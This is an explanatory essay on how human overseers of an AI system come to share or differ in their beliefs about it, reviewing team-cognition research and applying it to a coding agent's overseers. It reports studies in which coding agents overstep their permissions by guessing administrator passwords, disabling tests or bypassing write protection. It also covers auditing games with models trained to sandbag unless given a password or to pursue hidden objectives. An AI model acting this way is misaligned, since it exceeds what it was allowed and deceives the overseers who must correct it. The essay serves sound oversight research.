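# Shared mental models of an AI system across its human overseers

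## What overseers believe about an AI system, and when those beliefs count as shared

Organisations that use an AI system for work where mistakes can have serious consequences usually assign people to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Researchers and lawmakers call this human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or a legal rule requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. The organisation that deploys such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding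 its output (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar).

The Act's duty covers oversight while the system is in use. In a wider sense, an overseer is anyone assigned to monitor an AI system or intervene in what it does, either as it runs or at a later review. Most important systems have several overseers. Each relies on beliefs about how the system behaves, and these can differ from person to person. Psychologists who study teams call such beliefs mental models, and they have spent more than thirty years researching what happens when team members do or do not share them.

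### Oversight in layers

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers watch single outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, developers and technicians look at the system's behaviour over many cases and make slower, larger changes, such as retraining the system or redesigning the task around it. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts.

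Their worked example from hiring puts a different person in each layer. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, and an AI system transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager decides whether each applicant's score is usable, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician monitors benchmarks and fairness metrics across groups of applicants. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the other two report amount to unfair treatment. The manager might notice one garbled recording from a non-native speaker of English, while the technician sees only that a group's average score has drifted. Writing the roles down also revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, where two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

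The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several layers, and a layer can include several people. In air traffic control, front-line controllers and their supervisors both do real-time oversight, and Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between them as one way it could fail. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, goes further and argues that the quality of oversight depends more on the relationships among professional users, developers and the people affected by decisions than on the relationship between one designated human and one machine. Her paper is an opinion essay without measurements, but the hiring case is consistent with her argument, because the manager's report helps the technician only if the technician can tell what the manager would have considered normal.

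### A coding agent and its three overseers

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project without a person directing each step. Sometimes the agent lacks a permission it needs, for example because a folder is read-only or a server rejects its password. The agent can stop and ask a human for access, or it can try to get around the restriction by changing the folder's protection itself or using an employee's password that it finds in a file.

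Three people oversee this agent. The evaluation lead tests each version and studies the results in aggregate, which is systemic oversight. The shift monitor watches live runs and can halt them. The release manager decides whether a version goes into use and answers for its meeting the company's obligations, which is mostly compliance work. They hold different beliefs about what the agent does when it lacks a permission:

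- The evaluation lead expects it nearly always to stop and ask.
- The shift monitor expects it often to look for another route.
- The release manager expects it rarely to ask.

Each belief would be reasonable for some real system. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added faults, such as a read-only folder, to solvable software-repair tasks and gave eight coding models a tool for requesting human help. When only outside help could clear the fault, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro each filed a request in 93.7 percent of runs, Qwen3-Coder 480B in 49.4 percent and the smaller Qwen3-Coder 30B in 19.7 percent. The evaluation lead would be about right on the first two models and the release manager on the last. The shift monitor's expectation also has some basis, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, when it lacked the tool and only outside help could clear the fault, attempted at least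 one unsafe workaround in 18.0 percent of runs, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test.

The release manager and the shift monitor might both be right about the same agent, because one belief is about how often it asks and the other is about what it does when it doesn't ask. An agent that seldom asks isn't necessarily breaking a rule. The Qwen models, for example, tended to end the task and mark the result as unverified instead of asking.

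### Mental models, similarity and accuracy

*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) starts from Rouse and Morris's 1986 definition of a mental model as what allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Mental models simplify, and they can be useful without being true. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) cites the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary, a habit that works but reflects a poor understanding of the machine.

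A mental model also lasts longer than knowledge of the current situation. If the shift monitor misses an alert while looking at another screen, the monitor lacks a fact about one run, but the monitor's general beliefs about the agent may still match everyone else's.

Several people have a shared mental model when their mental models of the same thing lead them to similar predictions. According to the review, most authors think researchers should measure mental models by the expectations they produce rather than by how people represent the system. Overseers may therefore share a model in the situations they have met so far but not in others. For example, the evaluation lead may think the agent asks for access because its training made it cautious, while the shift monitor thinks it asks because it has a convenient tool for asking. They predict the same behaviour as long as the tool is there,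 so their models count as shared, but their predictions would differ if the tool were removed.

The two most important measures are similarity, which is how closely the overseers' mental models match each other, and accuracy, which is how closely a mental model matches what the system does. With a questionnaire, similarity can be the share of questions that two people answer alike, and accuracy can be the share that one person answers correctly. Judging correctness requires a baseline, which is sometimes hard to find. Lim and Klein, who studied combat teams, used the averaged judgements of three army captains. For a coding agent, the company can get a better baseline by running the agent and counting how often it does each thing, at least for situations that someone has tried.

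Overseers whose beliefs are highly accurate must also largely agree, but overseers who agree may still be wrong. Suppose the overseers must say, for each of twenty kinds of missing permission, whether the agent will ask for it. Whenever two of them give different answers, exactly one is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their errors. If each gets eighteen right, they can disagree on at most four. But two overseers who give identical answers to all twenty questions could have any score from zero to twenty.

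Similarity and accuracy can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

When their beliefs are *similar and accurate*, all three overseers expect the agent to make requests about as often as it does. The monitor can treat a request for access as routine and a long period without requests as odd, and the other two would interpret the same log the same way.

The overseers' beliefs can be similar but inaccurate. In this case, all three expect the agent nearly always to ask, but it rarely does. The evaluation lead writes no tests for workarounds, the monitor takes a quiet shift to mean that the agent had every permission it needed, and the release manager approves the next version. Nobody objects, because they all share the same expectation. Lim and Klein quote an earlier study in which Mathieu and colleagues warned that "teammates may share a common vision of their situation yet be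 wrong". Lim and Klein add that such a team may have little conflict and still pursue the wrong priorities. The lack of conflict makes the mistake hard for the team to notice.

Overseers' beliefs can be *different and accurate* when each person knows a different part of the system's behaviour. If every overseer had to answer every question, the arithmetic above would leave little room for this. The evaluation lead may know what the agent does with read-only folders, and the monitor what it does with rejected passwords. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), which had a second AI model continue real coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely of three coding models to get around a file's write protection. The same model reliably asked for help in the tests above, so such a split is easy to imagine. Team researchers have measures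 for such specialisation. One scores each member only on the knowledge that their own role requires, and another checks whether at least one member knows each important fact.

Overseers' beliefs can be *different and inaccurate*. The agent asks in about half of the runs where it lacks a permission, but the evaluation lead expects it to ask nearly always and the release manager expects it to ask rarely. Their error is easier to detect than a false belief the whole team shares, because anyone who compares the two forecasts can see that at least one must be wrong.

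Often one member of a team is right and the others are wrong. Researchers commonly average the members' scores into a team score, which hides who is right. This matters for oversight because a shift monitor who is right will look for workarounds and can halt the agent, but if only the release manager is right, that knowledge can't help during a live run until the manager passes it on.

### What overseers believe about each other

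Overseers also have second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about their colleagues' beliefs and can also be true or false. Huber and Lewis (2010) introduced the term "cross-understanding" for the group-level version, in which each member has an understanding of every other member's mental model. This is different from having similar mental models. The evaluation lead may know that the shift monitor expects workarounds, and think the monitor is wrong. Or the lead may wrongly assume that the monitor also expects the agent to ask, in which case they have a disagreement that neither knows about.

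Suppose the lead writes "no concerns about missing permissions" in a test report, meaning that the agent always asked for permission. The monitor, who assumes the agent will use workarounds, reads the same words to mean that the workarounds were harmless. Both are satisfied, so neither has a reason to raise the subject again. The 2022 review therefore distinguishes how similar people's views actually are from how similar they think their views are, which it calls perceived mutual understanding.

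In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that people can share a mental model even if they know different things, interpret them differently or disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. Lindley and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and a few illustrative cases, and have not yet tested the resulting framework. If the argument holds for oversight, the evaluation lead and the shift monitor could work well together without settling who is right, provided each knew what the other expected.

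### Disagreements that look alike

When one overseer wants to halt the agent and another wants to let it run, they may disagree about what the agent does, what it should do, or how much evidence justifies stopping it. An outside observer may be unable to tell which of these they disagree about.

Enough test runs would in principle settle a factual disagreement about what the agent does, but not a disagreement about what it should be allowed to do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 56.1 percent said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 23.4 percent said they would never let one delete files. The others would apparently at least consider granting these permissions. Two overseers who lack a shared rule could predict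 equally well that the agent will try to gain administrator access and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

The amount of evidence that justifies a halt depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants intervention. Let *p* be the probability that a run is going wrong, *h* the harm if nobody stops it, and *c* the harm from halting a run that was fine. Halting is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*). An overseer who thinks *h* is nine times as large as *c* should stop the run once *p* passes 10 percent, while one who thinks they are equal should wait until it passes 50 percent. If both put the probability at 20 percent, the first halts the agent and the second does not, although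 they believe the same things about it.

Suppose instead that both overseers use the 50 percent threshold but hold different beliefs about the agent. The evaluation lead thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is working around a permission, and the shift monitor thinks there is a 30 percent chance. Then an alert goes off that is ten times as likely when the agent is working around a permission as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the lead should now put the chance at about 9 percent and the monitor at about 81 percent, so again only one of them wants to halt the agent. More data on the agent's past behaviour would resolve this disagreement, but it would not have resolved the previous one.

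Research on shared mental models bears most directly on disagreements about what the system does, and the central question is which of these harm oversight and which are harmless or useful. If the release manager and the evaluation lead disagree about a situation that never arises, no decision changes. A disagreement can be useful, since a monitor who expects workarounds may catch one that a more trusting colleague would have missed. It can do damage when the evaluation lead skips a test, wrongly believing that the monitor is watching for the problem.

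## Whether teams with similar mental models perform better

The worry about overseers who hold different beliefs came from research on military teams. Cannon-Bowers and Salas noticed around 1990 that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. In a 1993 chapter written with Converse, they attributed this to shared mental models. If team members understand their work and one another in similar ways, each can predict what a colleague will need or do next and act without asking.

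The theory predicts that similar mental models help most when people depend on each other and have no time to talk. Suppose an alert about the coding agent goes off at night, while the evaluation lead is asleep. A shift monitor who thinks about the agent much as the lead does will know which log files the lead needs, and will save them before halting the run. A monitor who thinks about it differently may restart the agent and lose the evidence.

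Researchers have since tested the theory on thousands of teams. On average, teams with more similar mental models perform better, but the difference is modest. Much of the evidence comes from teams whose main job was to act together, whereas overseers must first notice that something is wrong.

### Models of the work and models of the team

The 1993 chapter listed four kinds of mental model that team members might share. The equipment model covers the technology and how it works. The task model covers procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them. The team model covers what members know about each other's skills, attitudes and habits. The team interaction model covers roles and who communicates with whom. Later researchers usually merge the equipment and task models into "taskwork", and the team and team interaction models into "teamwork".

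Overseers' knowledge of what the coding agent does when it lacks a permission is part of their equipment models, so it counts as taskwork knowledge. Knowing that the release manager reads only the first page of a test report is teamwork knowledge, so overseers can agree about the agent and still misjudge each other.

In these studies, having a "similar taskwork model" doesn't always mean having a similar forecast of what a machine will do. Lim and Klein gave soldiers 14 statements about procedures, equipment and tasks, and asked them to rate how closely each of the 91 possible pairs was related. One statement was that team members routinely maintain their weapons in the field. Two soldiers had similar models if they saw the same connections between the statements. This is different from two overseers giving the same answer to "what will the agent do if the server rejects its password?"

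### A flight simulator and 65 pooled studies

Mathieu and colleagues ran one of the best-known tests, in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a computer flight-combat simulation. Working alone, each student compared pairs of concepts, and the researchers used a network algorithm to score how closely partners' answers matched. Pairs whose models of either the task or the team were more similar later worked together better and performed better.

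Similarity was linked to performance only through the partners' coordination, cooperation and communication, and had no significant direct link. This fits the theory that similar models help by making coordination easier. It also suggests that similar models should do little for people who hardly need to coordinate. A shift monitor who watches a run alone and can halt it alone is close to that situation.

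*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) draws on far more data than one experiment with 56 pairs. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, and combines 231 correlations from 65 studies covering 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. The correlation between similarity and team performance was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure is corrected upward because imprecise questionnaires make relationships look weaker than they are. Without the correction, it was 0.25.

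A correlation of 0.30 means that similarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in performance (0.30 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for similarity has about a 60 percent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varies widely between settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the middle 80 percent of true correlations lie between 0.05 and 0.54, so similarity apparently makes almost no difference in some kinds of team.

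Unpublished studies probably don't explain the result, because it would take about 140 of them with null results to pull the correlation down to 0.05. How performance was measured matters more. The correlation was 0.37 when supervisors or other raters judged performance and 0.25 for objective measures such as simulation scores. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected such a gap, partly because raters may give higher marks to a team that visibly thinks alike.

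The link between shared knowledge and performance doesn't arise merely because friendly, smoothly running teams come to think alike and also perform well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus first predicted performance from cohesion and from how well members worked together, which explained 11.6 percent of the variation. Adding what members knew and how that knowledge was spread across the team raised the figure to 18.4 percent. However, this calculation combined similarity with other measures of team knowledge, so it doesn't show how much similarity alone contributed.

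Cognitive ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (Resick et al., 2010) studied 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task. Teams with higher average cognitive ability had more similar and more accurate mental models. Clever people may learn the same correct things about a task and also do it well, in which case making a team's beliefs more similar wouldn't by itself improve its results.

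### Similar or accurate?

Lim and Klein measured the similarity and accuracy of mental models separately in 71 combat teams of the Singapore army. Each team had seven or eight soldiers, whom the army had assigned at random. The soldiers filled in questionnaires ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle course with six tasks, such as laying an ambush or evacuating casualties, and trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team did each one.

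For taskwork models, accuracy correlated more strongly with performance (0.42) than similarity did (0.29). For teamwork models, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.21. But teams whose members had similar taskwork models also tended to have accurate ones, so Lim and Klein entered both taskwork measures into one regression, which estimates the weight of each while holding the other constant. In that regression, similarity had a larger weight (0.32) than accuracy (0.19).

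The reversal arises because the regression also controlled for battalion. The teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors. Without that control, the published correlations would give accuracy a weight of about 0.38 and similarity 0.08. So accuracy looks like the better predictor of performance across the whole sample, while similarity looks better within battalions. Controlling for battalion is sensible, since one battalion's assessors may have been more generous. Still, both weights are too imprecise to tell which is larger.

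In the 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled more studies, team performance had a correlation of 0.34 with the accuracy of members' mental models and 0.30 with their similarity. Each figure lies well within the other's margin of error, so neither is clearly the better predictor. Of three earlier studies that Lim and Klein cite, one found that teams with more accurate mental models performed better and two found no significant relationship.

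For oversight, the most worrying case is a team that firmly agrees on something false. Lim and Klein reasonably predicted that similarity would help only when the shared model is right, but they found no sign of this in their army study. The study was poorly suited to testing the prediction. Any two soldiers in a team had on average only about a fifth of their links between statements in common, and teams differed little from one another, so probably no team came close to agreeing on a false picture of its work. In a 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues, however, the best teams were those that shared high-quality models of teamwork.

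Whether accuracy matters also depends on the question. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the 2022 review, gives the example of people passing each other in a hallway, where it doesn't matter whether everyone keeps left or right as long as they all do the same. Overseers have some conventions of this kind, such as what to call an alert or who phones whom. But what the agent does with a read-only folder is a matter of fact, which agreement among the overseers won't change.

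### Knowing who knows what

In a rival account, team members needn't all know the same things, because they usually have different jobs. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s. In a team with a transactive memory system, members know different things, and each knows whom to ask. Moreland and colleagues used the idea to explain why teams whose members trained together outperformed teams whose members trained separately.

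An evaluation lead who knows about read-only folders and a shift monitor who knows about rejected passwords could work this way if each asked the other when necessary. Their beliefs about the agent would overlap little, but each would have to be right about what the other knows. If the lead wrongly thinks that the monitor understands passwords, neither will look for the gap in the team's knowledge.

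In the 2010 meta-analysis, transactive memory correlated more strongly with team performance than shared mental models did. Its correlation was 0.44, against 0.32 for the similarity and accuracy of mental models combined. The gap was wider for how well members worked together, at 0.62 against 0.29.

Some of that advantage comes from the way researchers measure transactive memory. Many questionnaires ask members whether they specialise, trust each other's knowledge and coordinate well, so a team that coordinates well will score highly on transactive memory almost by definition. When researchers measured only specialisation, the correlation with performance fell to 0.35, close to the 0.30 for similarity. The comparison is also indirect, because only four of the 65 studies examined both transactive memory and shared mental models.

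*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies and found the reverse ranking. Similar or accurate models now had the stronger correlation with performance, at 0.39 against 0.29 for transactive memory. Transactive memory kept the stronger correlation only with how well members worked together. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that modern teams are more specialised and spread out, and therefore depend more on a common understanding of the problem, but they didn't test this explanation.

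The 2017 results also call for caution because the paper reports 4,943 teams in its whole database but bases its performance estimate on 7,775. Either some teams were counted more than once, which would make the results look more precise than they are, or one of the totals is wrong. *Conditioning team cognition* (2021), by some of the same researchers, still cites the 2010 ranking. The safest reading is that both kinds of team knowledge are associated with better performance, but how they rank is unsettled.

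The two may be less opposed in practice than in theory. The 2022 review describes a 1998 study by Cooke and colleagues of teams ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates. Over time, members often became less specialised and learned more about each other's jobs, and teams in which this happened performed better. Overseers who begin with separate areas of knowledge might gain from learning even some of what their colleagues know.

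### A team's thinking as communication

Theories of shared mental models and transactive memory both treat a team's knowledge as something its individual members hold. In 2013, Cooke and colleagues proposed a different view, interactive team cognition, in which a team thinks through its members' interaction, chiefly their communication, and what each person knows is only one part of team cognition.

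If they are right, adding up individual questionnaires misses the most important part. Cooke argued in 2004 that researchers should test the team as a unit, for instance by having members agree on one set of answers. A confident member who talks the others out of a correct answer would then affect the score as he would affect the real work. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, very little research had followed this advice by 2022.

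Applied to oversight, this would shift attention from what the three overseers believe to what they tell each other. Suppose the monitor suspects that the agent is using an employee's password and the lead doesn't believe it. If the monitor mentions the suspicion at the shift handover and the lead runs a test, they have handled the problem well despite disagreeing. If both suspect it but each assumes the other has reported it, nobody reports it even though they agree.

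The flight-simulator study gives this view some support, because similar models were linked to performance only through the way the partners worked together. The pooled data are less favourable. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted performance from several factors at once, what members knew had a weight of 0.29, while how well they worked together had a weight of only 0.11. If interaction were all that mattered, one would expect the second weight to be larger. But overall ratings of teamwork are a crude substitute for the detailed records of communication that a proper test would need, so the result counts only weakly against Cooke's theory.

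### From acting together to catching errors

Overseers resemble combat teams once the monitor has spotted a workaround. They have to halt the run, secure the logs, warn the owner of the stolen password and keep that version of the agent out of use, and they should do this faster if they think alike. The theory gives much less reason to want similar beliefs when the workaround has yet to be noticed, because overseers who all trust the agent to ask permission are unlikely to check whether it does.

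One might therefore expect similar models to matter less in teams that mainly judge information. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected this too. They separated action teams, such as combat units and operating-room staff, from decision-making teams, such as managers who set a budget, and from project teams, such as engineers who develop a product. For performance, the results contradicted them:

| Type of team | Correlation of similar or accurate models with performance | Correlation of transactive memory with performance |
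|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Project | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Decision-making | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Similar or accurate mental models were more strongly linked to performance in decision-making teams than in action teams. This is mildly encouraging for applying the theory to oversight, because the evaluation lead and the release manager form a decision-making team when they decide whether a new version of the agent is ready. But these figures don't separate similarity from accuracy, so decision-making teams may benefit from having accurate models, with similarity adding little.

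The performance measures are a further problem. They were typically the number of targets destroyed in a simulation, the population left at the end of a simulated disaster, or ratings by supervisors or clients. An overseer's performance instead depends on how many failures they catch and how many harmless runs they halt. A team could be quick and well coordinated, earn a high rating, and still miss every failure its members didn't expect.

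Research on people who work with AI systems hasn't yet filled this gap. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reported in 2022 that nobody had yet shown a quantitative link between models shared by people and AI systems and better team performance. In one experiment it describes, only the robots shared a model with each other, and the researchers never measured what the human partner believed. In another, participants simply rated how well they and a virtual agent understood each other. The review is also mainly about AI systems that are teammates with models of their own, whereas a coding agent's overseers need to share beliefs about the agent whether or not it has any beliefs about them.

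A more recent experiment, reported in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), does deal with catching an AI system's mistakes. In it, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. Whenever a participant asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, and the researchers had put a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. Half of the participants had first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half had watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generates suggestions and how the software filters them.

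The researchers expected the longer explanation to improve people's oversight. Those who watched it correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked, but their finished letters contained more errors per word. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen letter from this group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about 68 percent of the time. They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions, relative to letter length. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions or how heavily they edited them, and their letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

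Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. There are two reasons for some caution about the finding. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way: faulty suggestions made up 22 percent of those accepted by the group with the short explanation and 11 percent in the group with the long one. In the main experiment, native English speakers made up two-thirds of the group with the short video but only 42 percent of the other group, which might account for some of the errors in the letters. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but they report no such check for errors in the finished letters.

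Even so, the result shows why "a better mental model" is too vague a goal for overseers. Participants who knew that the software filters its suggestions couldn't tell from this which suggestion contained a mistake. In other settings, knowing how a system works does help people intervene. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Perhaps this is because drivers can work out from that logic when the cruise control will fail. Overseers of the coding agent would similarly benefit from knowing which missing permissions lead it to try a workaround.

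Each participant in the writing experiment worked alone, so the experiment can't show how agreement among overseers affects performance. A direct test would put several people in charge of one AI system and vary how much their beliefs about it overlap while keeping the accuracy of those beliefs the same. Researchers could use the twenty kinds of missing permission from the earlier example and teach each of three overseers how the agent responds to ten of them. In some teams all three would learn the same ten, and in others each would learn a different set of ten. The researchers would then plant workarounds in the agent's runs and count how many each team caught, how many harmless runs it halted, and how long it took to respond.

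The 1993 theory predicts that teams whose members all learned the same ten kinds of workaround would respond faster. Teams whose members each learned a different ten could recognise more kinds between them, but only if the person who had learned the relevant kind saw the run or a colleague knew to ask them. Researchers could test transactive memory by telling some of these teams which member had learned which kinds. They could test Cooke's claim that team performance depends mostly on communication by letting some teams talk and forbidding others to.

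## Why overseers of the same system come to believe different things

Overseers' beliefs about a system depend on which of its outputs they happened to read, which tools they had to examine it, which version they learned on, and what their job taught them to expect. Even overseers who have read the same records sometimes disagree about what the records mean.

### Small and lopsided samples

Suppose that in 1 percent of its runs, the coding agent uses a password nobody gave it. The chance that someone who reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts never sees this behaviour is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is about 60 percent for a shift monitor who reads 50 transcripts and less than 1 percent for an evaluation lead who reads 500.

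| Random transcripts read | Chance of missing a 1 percent behaviour entirely | Highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The last column gives the misuse rate at which a sample of that size would have a one in twenty chance of being clean. A monitor with 50 clean transcripts therefore can't rule out that the agent misuses passwords in nearly 6 percent of its runs.

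The most likely outcome is that the lead has seen the behaviour and the monitor hasn't, even though both read carefully. Giving everyone the same amount to read doesn't help much. If the behaviour occurs in 1 percent of runs and three overseers each read 50 transcripts from different runs, there is about a 72 percent chance that at least one of them sees it and at least one doesn't. In that case, one overseer will report that it never happens, and another that it happens at least twice as often as it does. None of them can observe the true rate, because even one case in 50 is 2 percent.

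These figures assume random samples, which overseers seldom have. A monitor mostly reads runs that set off an alert. If the alert goes off in 80 percent of runs with a misused password and in 5 percent of the others, about 14 percent of the flagged runs will contain a misused password. The monitor will have a far worse opinion of the agent than the lead does, and will become more certain of it after reading more flagged runs.

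Some behaviours also appear only in particular circumstances. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden quirks and flaws. One quirk was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Someone who read 500 conversations with other users would see no sign of it.

Pooling transcripts ought to bring overseers' beliefs closer together, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that this would happen slowly. In controlled simulations, people revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy less than the evidence warranted, after both its successes and its failures.

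A small calculation shows how this could keep overseers' beliefs different. The lead initially expects misused passwords in 1 percent of runs, and the monitor expects them in 30 percent. Each holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier runs. Both then read the same 500 runs, five of which contain a misused password. The lead's estimate stays at 1 percent, and the monitor's should fall to about 6 percent. If the monitor gives each new run only half its proper weight, the monitor's estimate falls only to about 9 percent.

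### What each overseer can examine

The shift monitor reads transcripts. The evaluation lead can run new tests, and perhaps retrain the model or look at its internal activity. The release manager mostly reads what others have written.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Four teams with different access to the model examined it without knowing what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four found the objective. If those teams had been overseers of the same system, three would have raised an alarm that the fourth had no grounds for. But with only four teams, we can't tell from this result alone whether the difference came from access, skill or luck.

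In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) kept the investigators the same and changed their access. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

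For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, without learning how it had done so far. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the missed sandbagger's scores, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team had now judged two of the five models correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

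An overseer who could train that model would have correctly identified it as a sandbagger, while one who had only transcripts would probably have disagreed. Greater access didn't make the team accurate overall, though. Training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it could make them look like sandbaggers too. This evidence comes from one team in one game, against opponents who were trying to fool it.

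Human investigators can't audit a model afresh once they know its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

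With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered success to 22.3 percent. Models altered this way often produced false confessions, and the investigator followed them.

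The behaviours the investigator found also depended on its tools. One tool supplied summaries of test conversations that another program had already held with the model. With these summaries, the investigator detected the model's habit of agreeing with users, even when they were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with only chat. It questioned the model about a third as often in runs where it read the summaries. A release manager who gets a thorough test report may likewise stop looking for what the report leaves out.

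Overseers with identical access to a system can still reach different conclusions. In one test, the same investigator examined the same model 16 times, using a tool that breaks internal activity down into interpretable features. The investigator found the model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of the 16 runs, so two runs picked at random had a slightly better than even chance of disagreeing. Stronger investigators, human or AI, might use such tools more consistently.

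### Stale beliefs after an update

An overseer's belief can be right when it forms and wrong a month later because the system has changed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this problem with a game. Workers hired online decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting the advice earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which neither earned nor cost them anything.

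Workers who always accepted Marvin's answers would have earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Some workers got a version that made no new kinds of mistakes. It might now fail only on small blue squares, for example, and these workers did better than before. Others got an equally accurate version that made new kinds of mistakes. They did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn when it was wrong.

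Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The same update can therefore be safe for one overseer and dangerous for another. In their example, a hospital replaces a system that predicts which patients will need readmission with one that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. A doctor who had learned to trust the old system on elderly patients now has a false belief about the new one, while a colleague who always checked those cases herself is not misled.

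They also measured how often ordinary retraining keeps the old version's successes. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger sample always improved overall performance. But of the cases the old classifiers had got right, the new ones got only 40 to 76 percent right, depending on the task and the type of classifier. Those figures are weak evidence about today's language models, but the reason for them is general, since standard training rewards correct answers regardless of which ones the previous version got right.

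Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users can't tell how an update has changed a model's reasoning. These users may take longer to correct their mental models, or may defer to the new version simply because it is new. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to changes around the model, such as a redesigned interface or new oversight procedures. For example, removing the coding agent's tool for requesting help could make every overseer's forecast wrong even though the model itself hasn't changed.

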